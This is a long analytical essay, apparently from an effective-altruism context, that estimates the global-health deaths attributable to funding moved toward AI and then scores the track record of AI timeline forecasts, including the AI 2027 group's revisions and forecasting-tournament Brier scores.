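80,000 Hours named short timelines as its reason for the change, so the cause of the shift in people is clear, but its size is unknown. The reverse is true for money. Measuring the shift in people would require counts of the readers and advisees who went into global health before and after March 2025, which the announcement doesn't give. A reader posting as untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours should promise in advance to return to its broader focus if AI investment or progress falls below a stated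 level by 2030. Bowerman's post says only that the organisation will watch for signs that the strategy is going wrong, with "a reasonably high threshold" for changing it.

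## Estimating what global health lost

From 2023 to 2025, Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell $750 million less than it would have at its 2022 rate. To estimate how many deaths that money would have prevented, we need to know which grants it would have funded and how many deaths GiveWell's grants prevent per dollar.

### From bed nets to lives saved

In August 2025, GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to deliver bed nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The estimate starts from the cost of reaching one child:

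| Step | GiveWell's input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the children under five reached | $24 each | 400,000 children |
| Remove those who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 300,000 children |
| Multiply by the time a net protects them | 1.5 years | 450,000 years of protection |
| Work out how many would die of malaria without nets | 1.1% a year | 5,000 deaths |
| Apply the effect of nets on malaria deaths | 50% | 2,500 deaths prevented |

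Dividing the grant by 2,500 gives about $3,800 per child's death prevented. GiveWell then counts the older children and adults whom nets also save, and takes off 25% for risks in how the charity runs the campaign and about 5% for the effect on other funders. These changes roughly cancel out, leaving a final figure of $3,700 per life saved.

The $24 covers both buying and delivering the nets, although an earlier grant bought them. Each grant gets credit only for its share of the cost, so crediting either one with the whole campaign would count the same children twice.

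The malaria death rate is the most uncertain input. GiveWell thinks it could plausibly be from 0.44% to 1.8%. If nothing else changed, the cost per life saved would be about $9,000 at the lowest rate and $2,300 at the highest.

The deduction for other funders is small in Ituri but can be large elsewhere. If another donor would have paid for the same nets, GiveWell's money in effect buys whatever that donor does with the savings. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) put the chance of other funders replacing GiveWell's money at 20% to 60%, depending on the campaign, and reduced its estimate for Uganda by 32%.

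The same issue affects GiveWell's largest grant ever, $276 million for nets across the DRC. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant will buy 92 million nets, but only 46 million more nets will reach people than without it. The Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets there, and can now spend that money on delivery alone. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for about $4,100, but worries that having such a dominant donor could lead others to cut back.

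### What the trials found

Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review, pooled five randomised trials with 200,833 participants that compared treated nets with no nets. Nets reduced child deaths from all causes by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), which is 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected.

The 17% is consistent with GiveWell's 50% because GiveWell's figure covers only malaria deaths. GiveWell's inputs for Ituri imply 5.5 lives saved a year per 1,000 children protected, almost exactly the trial result. The Nigeria inputs in its *Against Malaria Foundation*, a report on a December 2024 grant, imply only 3.7, because malaria kills fewer children there. Using the trial average everywhere would overstate the benefit in places like Nigeria.

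The trials in the review took place between 1987 and 2001, before mosquitoes became widely resistant to the insecticide. Cochrane judged that the evidence on resistance was too weak to downgrade the result. In its 2023 report, GiveWell reduced its estimate of the effect by roughly 5% to 30% to account for resistance, depending on the place and the type of net.

GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a household survey from 2023–24 to compare families living near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border. One province had recently handed out nets and the other had not, and child deaths were lower where the nets were newer. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because neighbouring provinces can differ in other ways, and GiveWell is still reviewing an outside researcher's attempt to replicate the analysis. The survey also showed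 that protection fades quickly. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% did two years later, and about 20% did after three years.

Trials of the antibiotic azithromycin show how much can depend on who gets the treatment. *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 3,000 rural communities in Niger to three groups. Twice a year for two years, all children aged 1 to 59 months got azithromycin in the first group, only infants under 12 months got it in the second, and children got a placebo in the third. Across the trial, 5,503 of 382,586 children died. Treating all the children reduced deaths from 13.9 to 11.9 per 1,000 a year, or 14%. Treating only infants reduced infant deaths by 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

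Two other trials of treating only infants found no clear benefit. In *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival*, which covered 149,201 infants, the death rate was 11.8 per 1,000 a year with twice-yearly treatment and 11.9 with a placebo. *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* (Yago-Wienne, Toure and colleagues, 2026) added azithromycin to vitamin A campaigns in Burkina Faso and recorded 2.6 deaths per 1,000 a year with the drug and 2.5 with a placebo. It covered 302,668 infants, but the researchers had planned for a death rate of 10 per 1,000. Because so few infants died, the result is compatible with anything from a 25% fall in mortality to a 46% rise.

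In July 2026, Coefficient Giving cited the 14% result when it described a $6.3 million grant to Helen Keller International to give infants in Burkina Faso azithromycin alongside vitamin A campaigns. If the programme treats only infants, that result doesn't apply. The charity had already helped test almost the same programme there without finding an effect. The evidence is much better for treating all children under five. *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* reports that large programmes in Burkina Faso and three other countries now do this.

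Effects can also shrink as conditions change. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer deaths on average among children aged 6 to 59 months, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates its latest vitamin A grant very highly, because it can direct the money to where the supplements help most.

### Putting a price on $750 million

GiveWell did a simple version of the conversion in October 2023, when it announced Coefficient Giving's $300 million commitment. GiveWell calculated that the money would save 60,000 lives at about $5,000 a life. It said the true number was probably lower, partly because some of its grants cost closer to $7,500 a life. The same calculation for $750 million gives 150,000 deaths at $5,000 a life and 100,000 at $7,500.

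The higher cost per life saved is better for estimating the loss, because the $5,000 figure is an average and a cut falls first on the grants closest to the funding bar. The loss therefore depends on the marginal cost, which is what GiveWell would have paid per life saved with the extra money.

GiveWell's funding bar offers a way to estimate what global health lost. GiveWell scores grants as multiples of a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people living on $2.15 a day, counting only what the cash lets them buy. It sets the bar partly by how much money it expects to have (GiveWell 2026). The bar was 10 times the benchmark in October 2023, 8 times by December 2024 and 6 times by May 2026.

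If a grant at 10 times the benchmark costs $7,500 per life saved, one at 8 times costs about $9,400 and one at 6 times about $12,500, provided that saving lives makes up the same share of the benefits. GiveWell's 2023 estimates for nets follow nearly the same inverse relationship, ranging from $3,000 per life at 23 times the benchmark to $8,000 at 9 times. The cost per life also varies between grants, even for the same treatment. In an example from GiveWell (2024), seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria saves a life for $3,000. GiveWell put the cost at $7,337 per life for a grant for the same medicine in Mozambique a year later.

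GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 to 6 in 2026 as its expected funding grew, but most of its grants are still well above 6. It estimates that the change may add around $90 million of grants this year, out of a total approaching $1 billion. It would therefore be a mistake to price the whole shortfall at $12,500, which would reduce the toll to 60,000.

The earlier drop from 10 to 8 matters more because it happened while funding was down. GiveWell tries to set its bar so that it can fund every programme it finds that clears it. So by the end of 2024, it expected to have enough money for every programme it found that scored 8 or more, even without the missing money from Coefficient Giving. More money in 2025 would mostly have gone to grants costing over $9,400 per life saved. If the $500 million missing in 2023 and 2024 would have saved lives at $7,500 each, and the $250 million missing in 2025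 at $9,400 each, the upper limit is about 93,000 deaths.

This estimate could be too low, because GiveWell can fund only what its researchers find. If it had been surer of its income, it might have hired more researchers earlier and found more programmes above the bar. Its research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in the past two years.

GiveWell used to base its benchmark on a cash programme run by the charity GiveDirectly. It now thinks that programme is three to four times as good as it had believed, but it kept the old scale so that scores would stay comparable. "6 times the benchmark" therefore doesn't mean "6 times as good as cash". Nets that score 16, for example, are four or five times as good as GiveDirectly's cash.

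### Why the real loss is smaller

The ceiling assumes that every missing dollar would have gone to preventing deaths, but some GiveWell grants have other aims. For example, a recent $10.2 million grant to add iron to wheat flour in India should reduce anaemia for about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each. Losing a grant like that does real harm, but mostly not by causing deaths.

Other donors may also have made up some of the difference. GiveWell's cost per life already allows for other funders of a programme stepping in, so deducting that here would count it twice. But it doesn't allow for GiveWell's own donors giving more because Coefficient Giving gave less. When GiveWell announced the cut, it told donors it needed strong growth in donations to fill the gap. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) puts individual donations at $516 million in its 2025 reporting year, with returning donors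 giving 77% more than the year before. Nobody knows how much of this was a response to the cut.

Finally, some of the money stayed in health. Coefficient Giving's own bar was about 2,000 on its scale from 2023, or about 9 on GiveWell's scale by Coefficient Giving's latest conversion. That is between GiveWell's bars of 10 and 8, so a dollar that moved from GiveWell to one of Coefficient Giving's health programmes probably did about as much good as before.

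Putting these together gives a formula. Start with $750 million, multiply by the share that AI work displaced, the share that would have gone to preventing deaths and the share that other donors did not replace, then divide by the cost per life. The percentages below are illustrations, since nobody has measured them:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced by AI work | 20% | 50% | 80% |
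| Would have gone to preventing deaths | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Not replaced by other donors | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Cost per life | $9,400 | $8,000 | $7,500 |
| Deaths | about 5,000 | about 26,000 | about 72,000 |

The displaced share affects the estimate most and is the hardest to find out. If AI explains only a fifth of the cut, the formula gives at most 20,000 deaths, even if all the money would have gone to preventing deaths and nobody replaced any of it.

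### The 2025 aid cuts

Governments spend far more on health in poor countries than private donors do. *Financing Global Health 2025* (Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, 2025) estimates that international health aid fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, to about $39 billion. The United States accounted for most of the fall. It cut its contribution by more than $9 billion, about 36 times the $250 million a year missing from Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell.

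The best-known projection of the resulting deaths comes from Cavalcanti and colleagues' 2025 Lancet paper, *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*. They compared death rates in 133 countries with how much the US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent per person in each between 2001 and 2021. They estimated that the agency had prevented about 91 million deaths, and that steep cuts would cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including over 4.5 million among children under five.

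The weak point of this method is that countries that received more from USAID may have had falling death rates for other reasons, such as better government or money from other donors. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but they can't be sure their statistical model accounted for all of them.

*How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) combines US spending on each type of programme with existing estimates of the lives such programmes save. It estimates that US aid saves about 3.3 million lives a year, half of them through HIV treatment. This method avoids the problem of comparing countries, but it relies on the estimates for each programme. Using the total as the death toll of the cuts also assumes that all the aid stopped and nobody replaced it.

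Plans also kept changing. In July 2025, the Global Fund's team for the DRC told GiveWell it would probably have to drop net campaigns in two provinces in 2026. By February 2026, it thought it might be able to keep its original commitments. A projection based on the July statement would have counted deaths that may never happen.

GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in its 2025 reporting year to fill urgent gaps left by the cuts, with more than half of the money for preventing malaria. It had added around $50 million by July 2026, including grants for HIV treatment and family planning. The 2025 grants equal less than 1% of the fall in American health aid, so private donors could fill only selected gaps.

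The cuts made each dollar of private giving more valuable in some places, because other funders were less likely to step in. In Ituri, GiveWell reduced its deduction for other funders from 15% to 5%, which by itself raises its estimate of lives saved per dollar by about 12%. But its overall score for the campaign fell from 19 to 16 times the benchmark, because it became more worried that nets would go missing and that people wouldn't use them.

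This makes little difference for money that left global health in 2023 and 2024, before the cuts. Critics have a better case about 2025, when Coefficient Giving's support stayed at $100 million while governments cut aid. Even then, money was not GiveWell's only constraint. It raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year and directed $427 million, partly because it now aims to start each year with enough money for that year's grants. An extra $250 million from Coefficient Giving might not have reached clinics before 2026.

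### How proven is "proven"?

People who object to the move to AI often contrast its speculative benefits with "proven" health programmes. *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a March 2024 Wired article by the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, challenged that confidence. Wenar argued that charities and their evaluators advertise the lives they save but say little about the people aid harms. For example, charities can hire health workers away from government clinics, which may increase infant deaths, and aid can lead to more attacks by armed groups. Wenar also thought that GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life made guesswork look precise.

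The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Anti-Philanthropic Misdirection* (2024) that listing harms without weighing them against the benefits is misleading, and that Wenar had given no good reason to think the harms were larger. Chappell added that discouraging giving can also cause deaths.

The bed net and azithromycin trials answer part of Wenar's criticism because they counted deaths from every cause, so their results already subtract any child deaths the programmes caused from those they prevented. The trials would miss harms that occur outside the study area, affect the treatment and control groups equally, or take longer than the trial to appear. Antibiotic resistance could be one such harm, and the World Health Organization originally recommended azithromycin only for infants because of that risk.

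GiveWell's models have a line for benefits and downsides that the main calculation leaves out. For Ituri, this line raises the score by 53%. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether GiveWell has looked as hard for harms as for extra benefits.

GiveWell largely agrees with Wenar about precision. It calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. It also admitted in its 2023 report on nets that it had done too little to check whether its past predictions came true. The DRC survey analysis is one attempt to fix that.

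Randomised trials show that nets prevent child deaths, but the number of deaths a particular grant will prevent is a forecast. GiveWell's best guess for the $276 million grant is 16 times its benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8. The evidence for nets is still far better than anyone has for a donation's effect on the risk from AI. Anyone who accepts Wenar's doubts about how much good health aid does, though, must also lower their estimate of how many people died because money moved away from it.

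## Checking the record of AI forecasts

Moving money to AI could have been the right decision even if it led to more deaths, provided the forecasts behind it were good enough to act on. Critics say people have been wrongly predicting human-level AI for seventy years. Defenders answer that recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Both sides have plenty of examples, so a fair comparison needs a rule for what counts as a correct forecast.

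### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, we need a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. He gave no probability and didn't specify whose code he meant. He later said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, then clarified that he meant many teams, not all of them. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, who argues against AI forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as explaining away a failed prediction. Bouchard may be right, but we can't show that without an agreed rule for scoring the forecast.

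The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In 2022, the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters, who have proven records on short-range questions, gave this outcome a 2.3% chance. Their Brier score is therefore (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Specialists gave it an 8.6% chance,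 so their score is only slightly better, at 0.84.

Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's expected score. If lower scores are better, someone who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0%, and 0.13 by saying 30%. One question isn't enough to judge a forecaster's record, because events correctly given a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

Forecasts of test results are the easiest to settle. Forecasts of general AI are harder, because people disagree about what would count. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 of a system that could do any human *task*, and by 2116 of one that could do any human *occupation*. The wording moved the date by 69 years, even though, as Bouchard points out in *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance*, a system that could do any task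 should logically be able to do any occupation. The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

Forecasts about AI's effect on the economy take years to check, and factors other than AI affect the same statistics. Forecasts about human survival are even harder to check. A year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the risk over the century is 1% or 20%, so even decades of survival would do little to show which estimate is right.

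### The sceptics' case

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to attract attention but far enough off that few people will check. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Critics still quote that finding, although Katja Grace, who runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

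Professional futurists haven't done better. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu checked predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil. He recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* finding that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

The record of failed AI forecasts is a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but it is weak evidence about any particular arrival date for human-level AI. If human-level AI ever arrives, every forecast of an earlier date will have been wrong, so we would see a long run of failures whether it was two years away or two hundred.

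Grace's surveys give sceptics a different argument, because the median forecasts are unstable. The median forecast for a machine that can do any task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The median for any occupation fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two rounds, so researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts. But forecasts that shift by 13 or 48 years in one year aren't precise enough to plan a budget around.

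Opinion can also reverse within months. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, expected dates moved closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then in the second half of the year moved even later than before. Bouchard noted that the forecast on the site Metaculus had gone from 2030 to 2033 within the year, and compared this to Elon Musk predicting every year since about 2018 that Teslas would drive themselves within about a year. Bouchard joked that at this rate the forecast would be 2057 by the time 2033 arrived, but conceded in a footnote that the extrapolation is ridiculous.

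In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than one in 1,000. Bouchard argues that general intelligence means learning new things quickly from little experience, whereas current systems build up a large set of skills very slowly, and making them bigger won't change that. In an undated comment on the forum, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI within the next decade at much less than one in 10,000.

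Bouchard also says that all AGI forecasts are guesses, including this one, which is hard to reconcile with a probability as low as 0.1%. To justify that number, a forecaster would have to be wrong only about once in a thousand judgments of this kind. The cautious groups Bouchard recommends were much less certain. The tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a machine that can do any task a 10% chance by 2027. In another survey, 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. One commenter replied that someone who picks "unlikely" may still mean more than 10%, and another pointed out that people vary a lot in what they mean by the word.

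In April 2025, Bouchard's *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited the fact that no model had reached 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. Commenters objected that the test was only weeks old and that scores on such tests often jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored above 50% that December. Bouchard had already written that a high score would show only incremental progress, so the result doesn't refute the forecast, but it removes one of the reasons for it.

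Bouchard also cited a study by the research group METR in which AI assistants made programmers 19% slower. METR has since found a speed-up of 4% to 20% in newer work, and believes the true figure is higher because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at about four times. That estimate is probably too high, since the programmers in METR's first study mistakenly thought AI had made them faster.

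One of Bouchard's forecasts is easy to score. In late 2025, Bouchard saw essentially no chance that self-driving cars would make up 1% of American vehicles (2.8 million) within five years. Waymo then had about 2,000 cars in its commercial fleet.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for scepticism without assuming that AI progress will slow down. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but never became independent agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out the current version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society changes. For example, if AI designs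 new drugs in a week, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. They don't treat this limit as fixed, and want to find out how to make trials faster.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that progress on tests shows how close AI is to automating its own research, a step that most forecasts of an explosion in capabilities rely on. Most tests use tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

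Kapoor and colleagues take AI risks seriously, but they want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on making models safe. The disagreement is mostly about how to spend an AI budget, so it doesn't support moving money from AI back to bed nets.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The 2022 tournament is the best available test of whether forecasters expect too much of AI. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Four were about AI tests: the olympiad, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). For each result that AI reached, this table gives the probability the forecasters had assigned to it, with the Brier score calculated as before:

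| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Specialists | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

On average, both groups did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the other group and were further off. Their long timelines for AGI come from the same tournament, which took place before ChatGPT was released, so their record on the questions settled so far is relevant to anyone who quotes those timelines.

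These four questions all had surprisingly good results for AI, so they don't show that the boldest forecaster is usually right. Someone who always predicted spectacular progress would have got all four right but would have been wrong about green technology. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that current trends will continue.

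Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate is especially relevant because Cotra made it while working at Coefficient Giving. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. The median was about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from around 15% to 35%. In late 2023, Cotra expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs in about thirteen years. We can't check any of these dates yet, but with each update Cotra concluded that the previous date was too late.

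Cotra had to rely on biological comparisons partly because there were few trends to measure in 2020. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that people who distrust speculation and want solid data once had reason to expect long timelines, but may no longer have one.

METR's measurements are the most widely used data of this kind. METR times people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length was a few seconds for GPT-2 and on the order of ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. By March, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test new models.

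In mathematics, AI results have gone well beyond tests. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The theorem Simon and Newell predicted has therefore arrived, at most about sixty years late. This fits what Kapoor and colleagues say about easily checked tasks, since a computer can verify every line of such a proof, but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that progress has been slow.

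### How the AI 2027 dates moved

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, described it in *Introducing AI 2027* as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, already had a median forecast of 2028, but the group kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year. Critics nonetheless often treat the scenario as a firm prediction that has since slipped.

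In early 2026, newspapers including the *Guardian* reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed its forecast back by several years. The real change was smaller. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that reporters had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one. A median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and it can be years later than the most likely year.

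The group has also published its authors' past forecasts. These are the medians for AGI given by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the authors:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
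| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Bouchard, looking only at 2025, saw forecast dates slip by two to four years in seven months. But Lifland's date had moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, and Kokotajlo's had been about 2070 in 2018. Neither trend is much help in predicting the next revision.

The reasons for the revisions matter more than their direction. Lifland moved his forecast later in mid-2025, partly because of errors in the group's model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts earlier because the task lengths METR measures were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length AI would need to handle to replace human programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That was a judgment, and another forecaster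 could look at the same model and keep the estimate at three years.

The group has also scored its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. The update also listed missed predictions, including that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, that leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario, and that a survey had not shown the expected rise in public attention to AI. The group chose the measures and graded its own work, but progress at about three-quarters of the predicted pace makes the scenario a much better forecast than most of those from 2022.

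In August 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting how the years up to 2026 would go. Collier (2026) checked the predictions in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called them "frighteningly accurate".

The group moved its dates again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

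Their main new evidence was METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes the study. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. On that estimate, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (80% of 0.9 is 0.72). In the AI Futures Project's model, a speedup this large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

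The estimate depends heavily on how METR rates the difficulty of the tests. Under other reasonable assumptions, progress sped up by between 1.1 and 2.9 times. At 1.1, the same calculation implies that AI sped up progress by only 8%, which would leave little reason to revise the dates. Outsiders can't easily check which assumption is best, because the public version of the report leaves out the detailed evidence on why progress sped up, and METR says its 80% figure is a guess.

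Lifland and colleagues used several other methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods extend the same recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

The forecast may also be impossible to score. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which some of its members had not done before. If governments or companies slow AI development in 2027 and the predicted systems don't appear, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

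### Two doubters who changed their minds

In a March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger conceded that people with short timelines had been more accurate. Berger had spent most of the previous decade on global health and wellbeing, and had doubted that AI risk was as important or as easy to reduce as colleagues believed, so Berger was not claiming credit for an earlier prediction. Berger now sees continued fast progress as the default, but adds in a footnote that expecting trends to continue is exactly how bubbles form. Coefficient Giving still spreads its AI grants over many possible futures and has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

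Dylan Matthews, whose 2015 article started the public argument, wrote in April 2026 that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at predicting, or less interested in trying, than Matthews had thought. Matthews had also distrusted any argument that required much imagination.

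*The AI people have been right a lot* concedes less than its title suggests. Matthews regrets dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, but doesn't regret disagreeing with others about the danger, and points out that the people at that conference disagreed about it then and still do. Matthews still thinks AI is unlikely to make the economy grow by 30% a year, but now listens to people who predict it.

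The evidence for trusting these forecasters is mixed. Matthews says that Cotra and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and that their main error was to underestimate the companies' revenue. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and when Matthews wrote, the actual figure was on course for $650–700 billion. These were dated predictions about things people can count. But Matthews also uses hindsight to pick out three people from the 2015 conference who later did important work. Elon Musk spoke on the main panel there too, and his later predictions about self-driving cars were wrong year after year. Matthews also discloses a current job at Coefficient Giving.

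A reader of Matthews's post who had thought AI was a "nothingburger" now agreed that the AI safety community had been right, even too cautious, about progress. The reader wrote that whether the community had done anything to reduce the risk was "a different debate". Supporters often fail to separate these two claims.

### What a sceptic can still claim

Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would pass tests, so sceptics can no longer say that people who worry about AI always expect too much too soon. The forecasters with the best general records underestimated progress the most, and the pattern has continued into 2026.

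This doesn't tell us when general AI will arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 50% chance by the end of 2027, roughly the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and another agrees with Bouchard and gives it less than 0.1%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome a probability of nearly 100%, about twice what the first forecaster gave it. If it has arrived, the first forecaster will have given that outcome at least 500 times the probability the sceptic did. An undecided donor should therefore move only a little towards Bouchard's view if general AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, though that result would count more heavily against anyone who had given it a 95% chance. This comparison assumes that both forecasters agree on what counts as general AI, and Bouchard's test of fast, efficient learning isn't the same as beating experts at their jobs.

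The record is even less useful for judging forecasts of disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views about such risks, so a correct prediction about the olympiad medal or the price of hydrogen isn't a reason to trust someone more about extinction. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom judges that AGI exists.

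Sceptics today are most useful when they accept fast progress and ask for evidence about the later steps. A donor who gives 90% weight to Bouchard and 10% to the AI Futures Project still has to plan for a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top experts within about a year. That is too high to ignore, which is why some commenters told Bouchard that even a modest chance of AGI justifies the spending. But to compare an AI grant with bed nets, the donor must multiply that 5% by the chance that such AI leads to disaster, and then by how much the grant would reduce that chance. No tournament has tested either of the last two numbers. Another commenter pointed out that some groups have tried to slow AI down while others have helped to build it, so they are unlikely to have all made the world safer.

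## Judging what the money spent on AI achieved

A donor can be right that powerful AI is coming soon and still fund work that fails to make it safer or makes it more dangerous.

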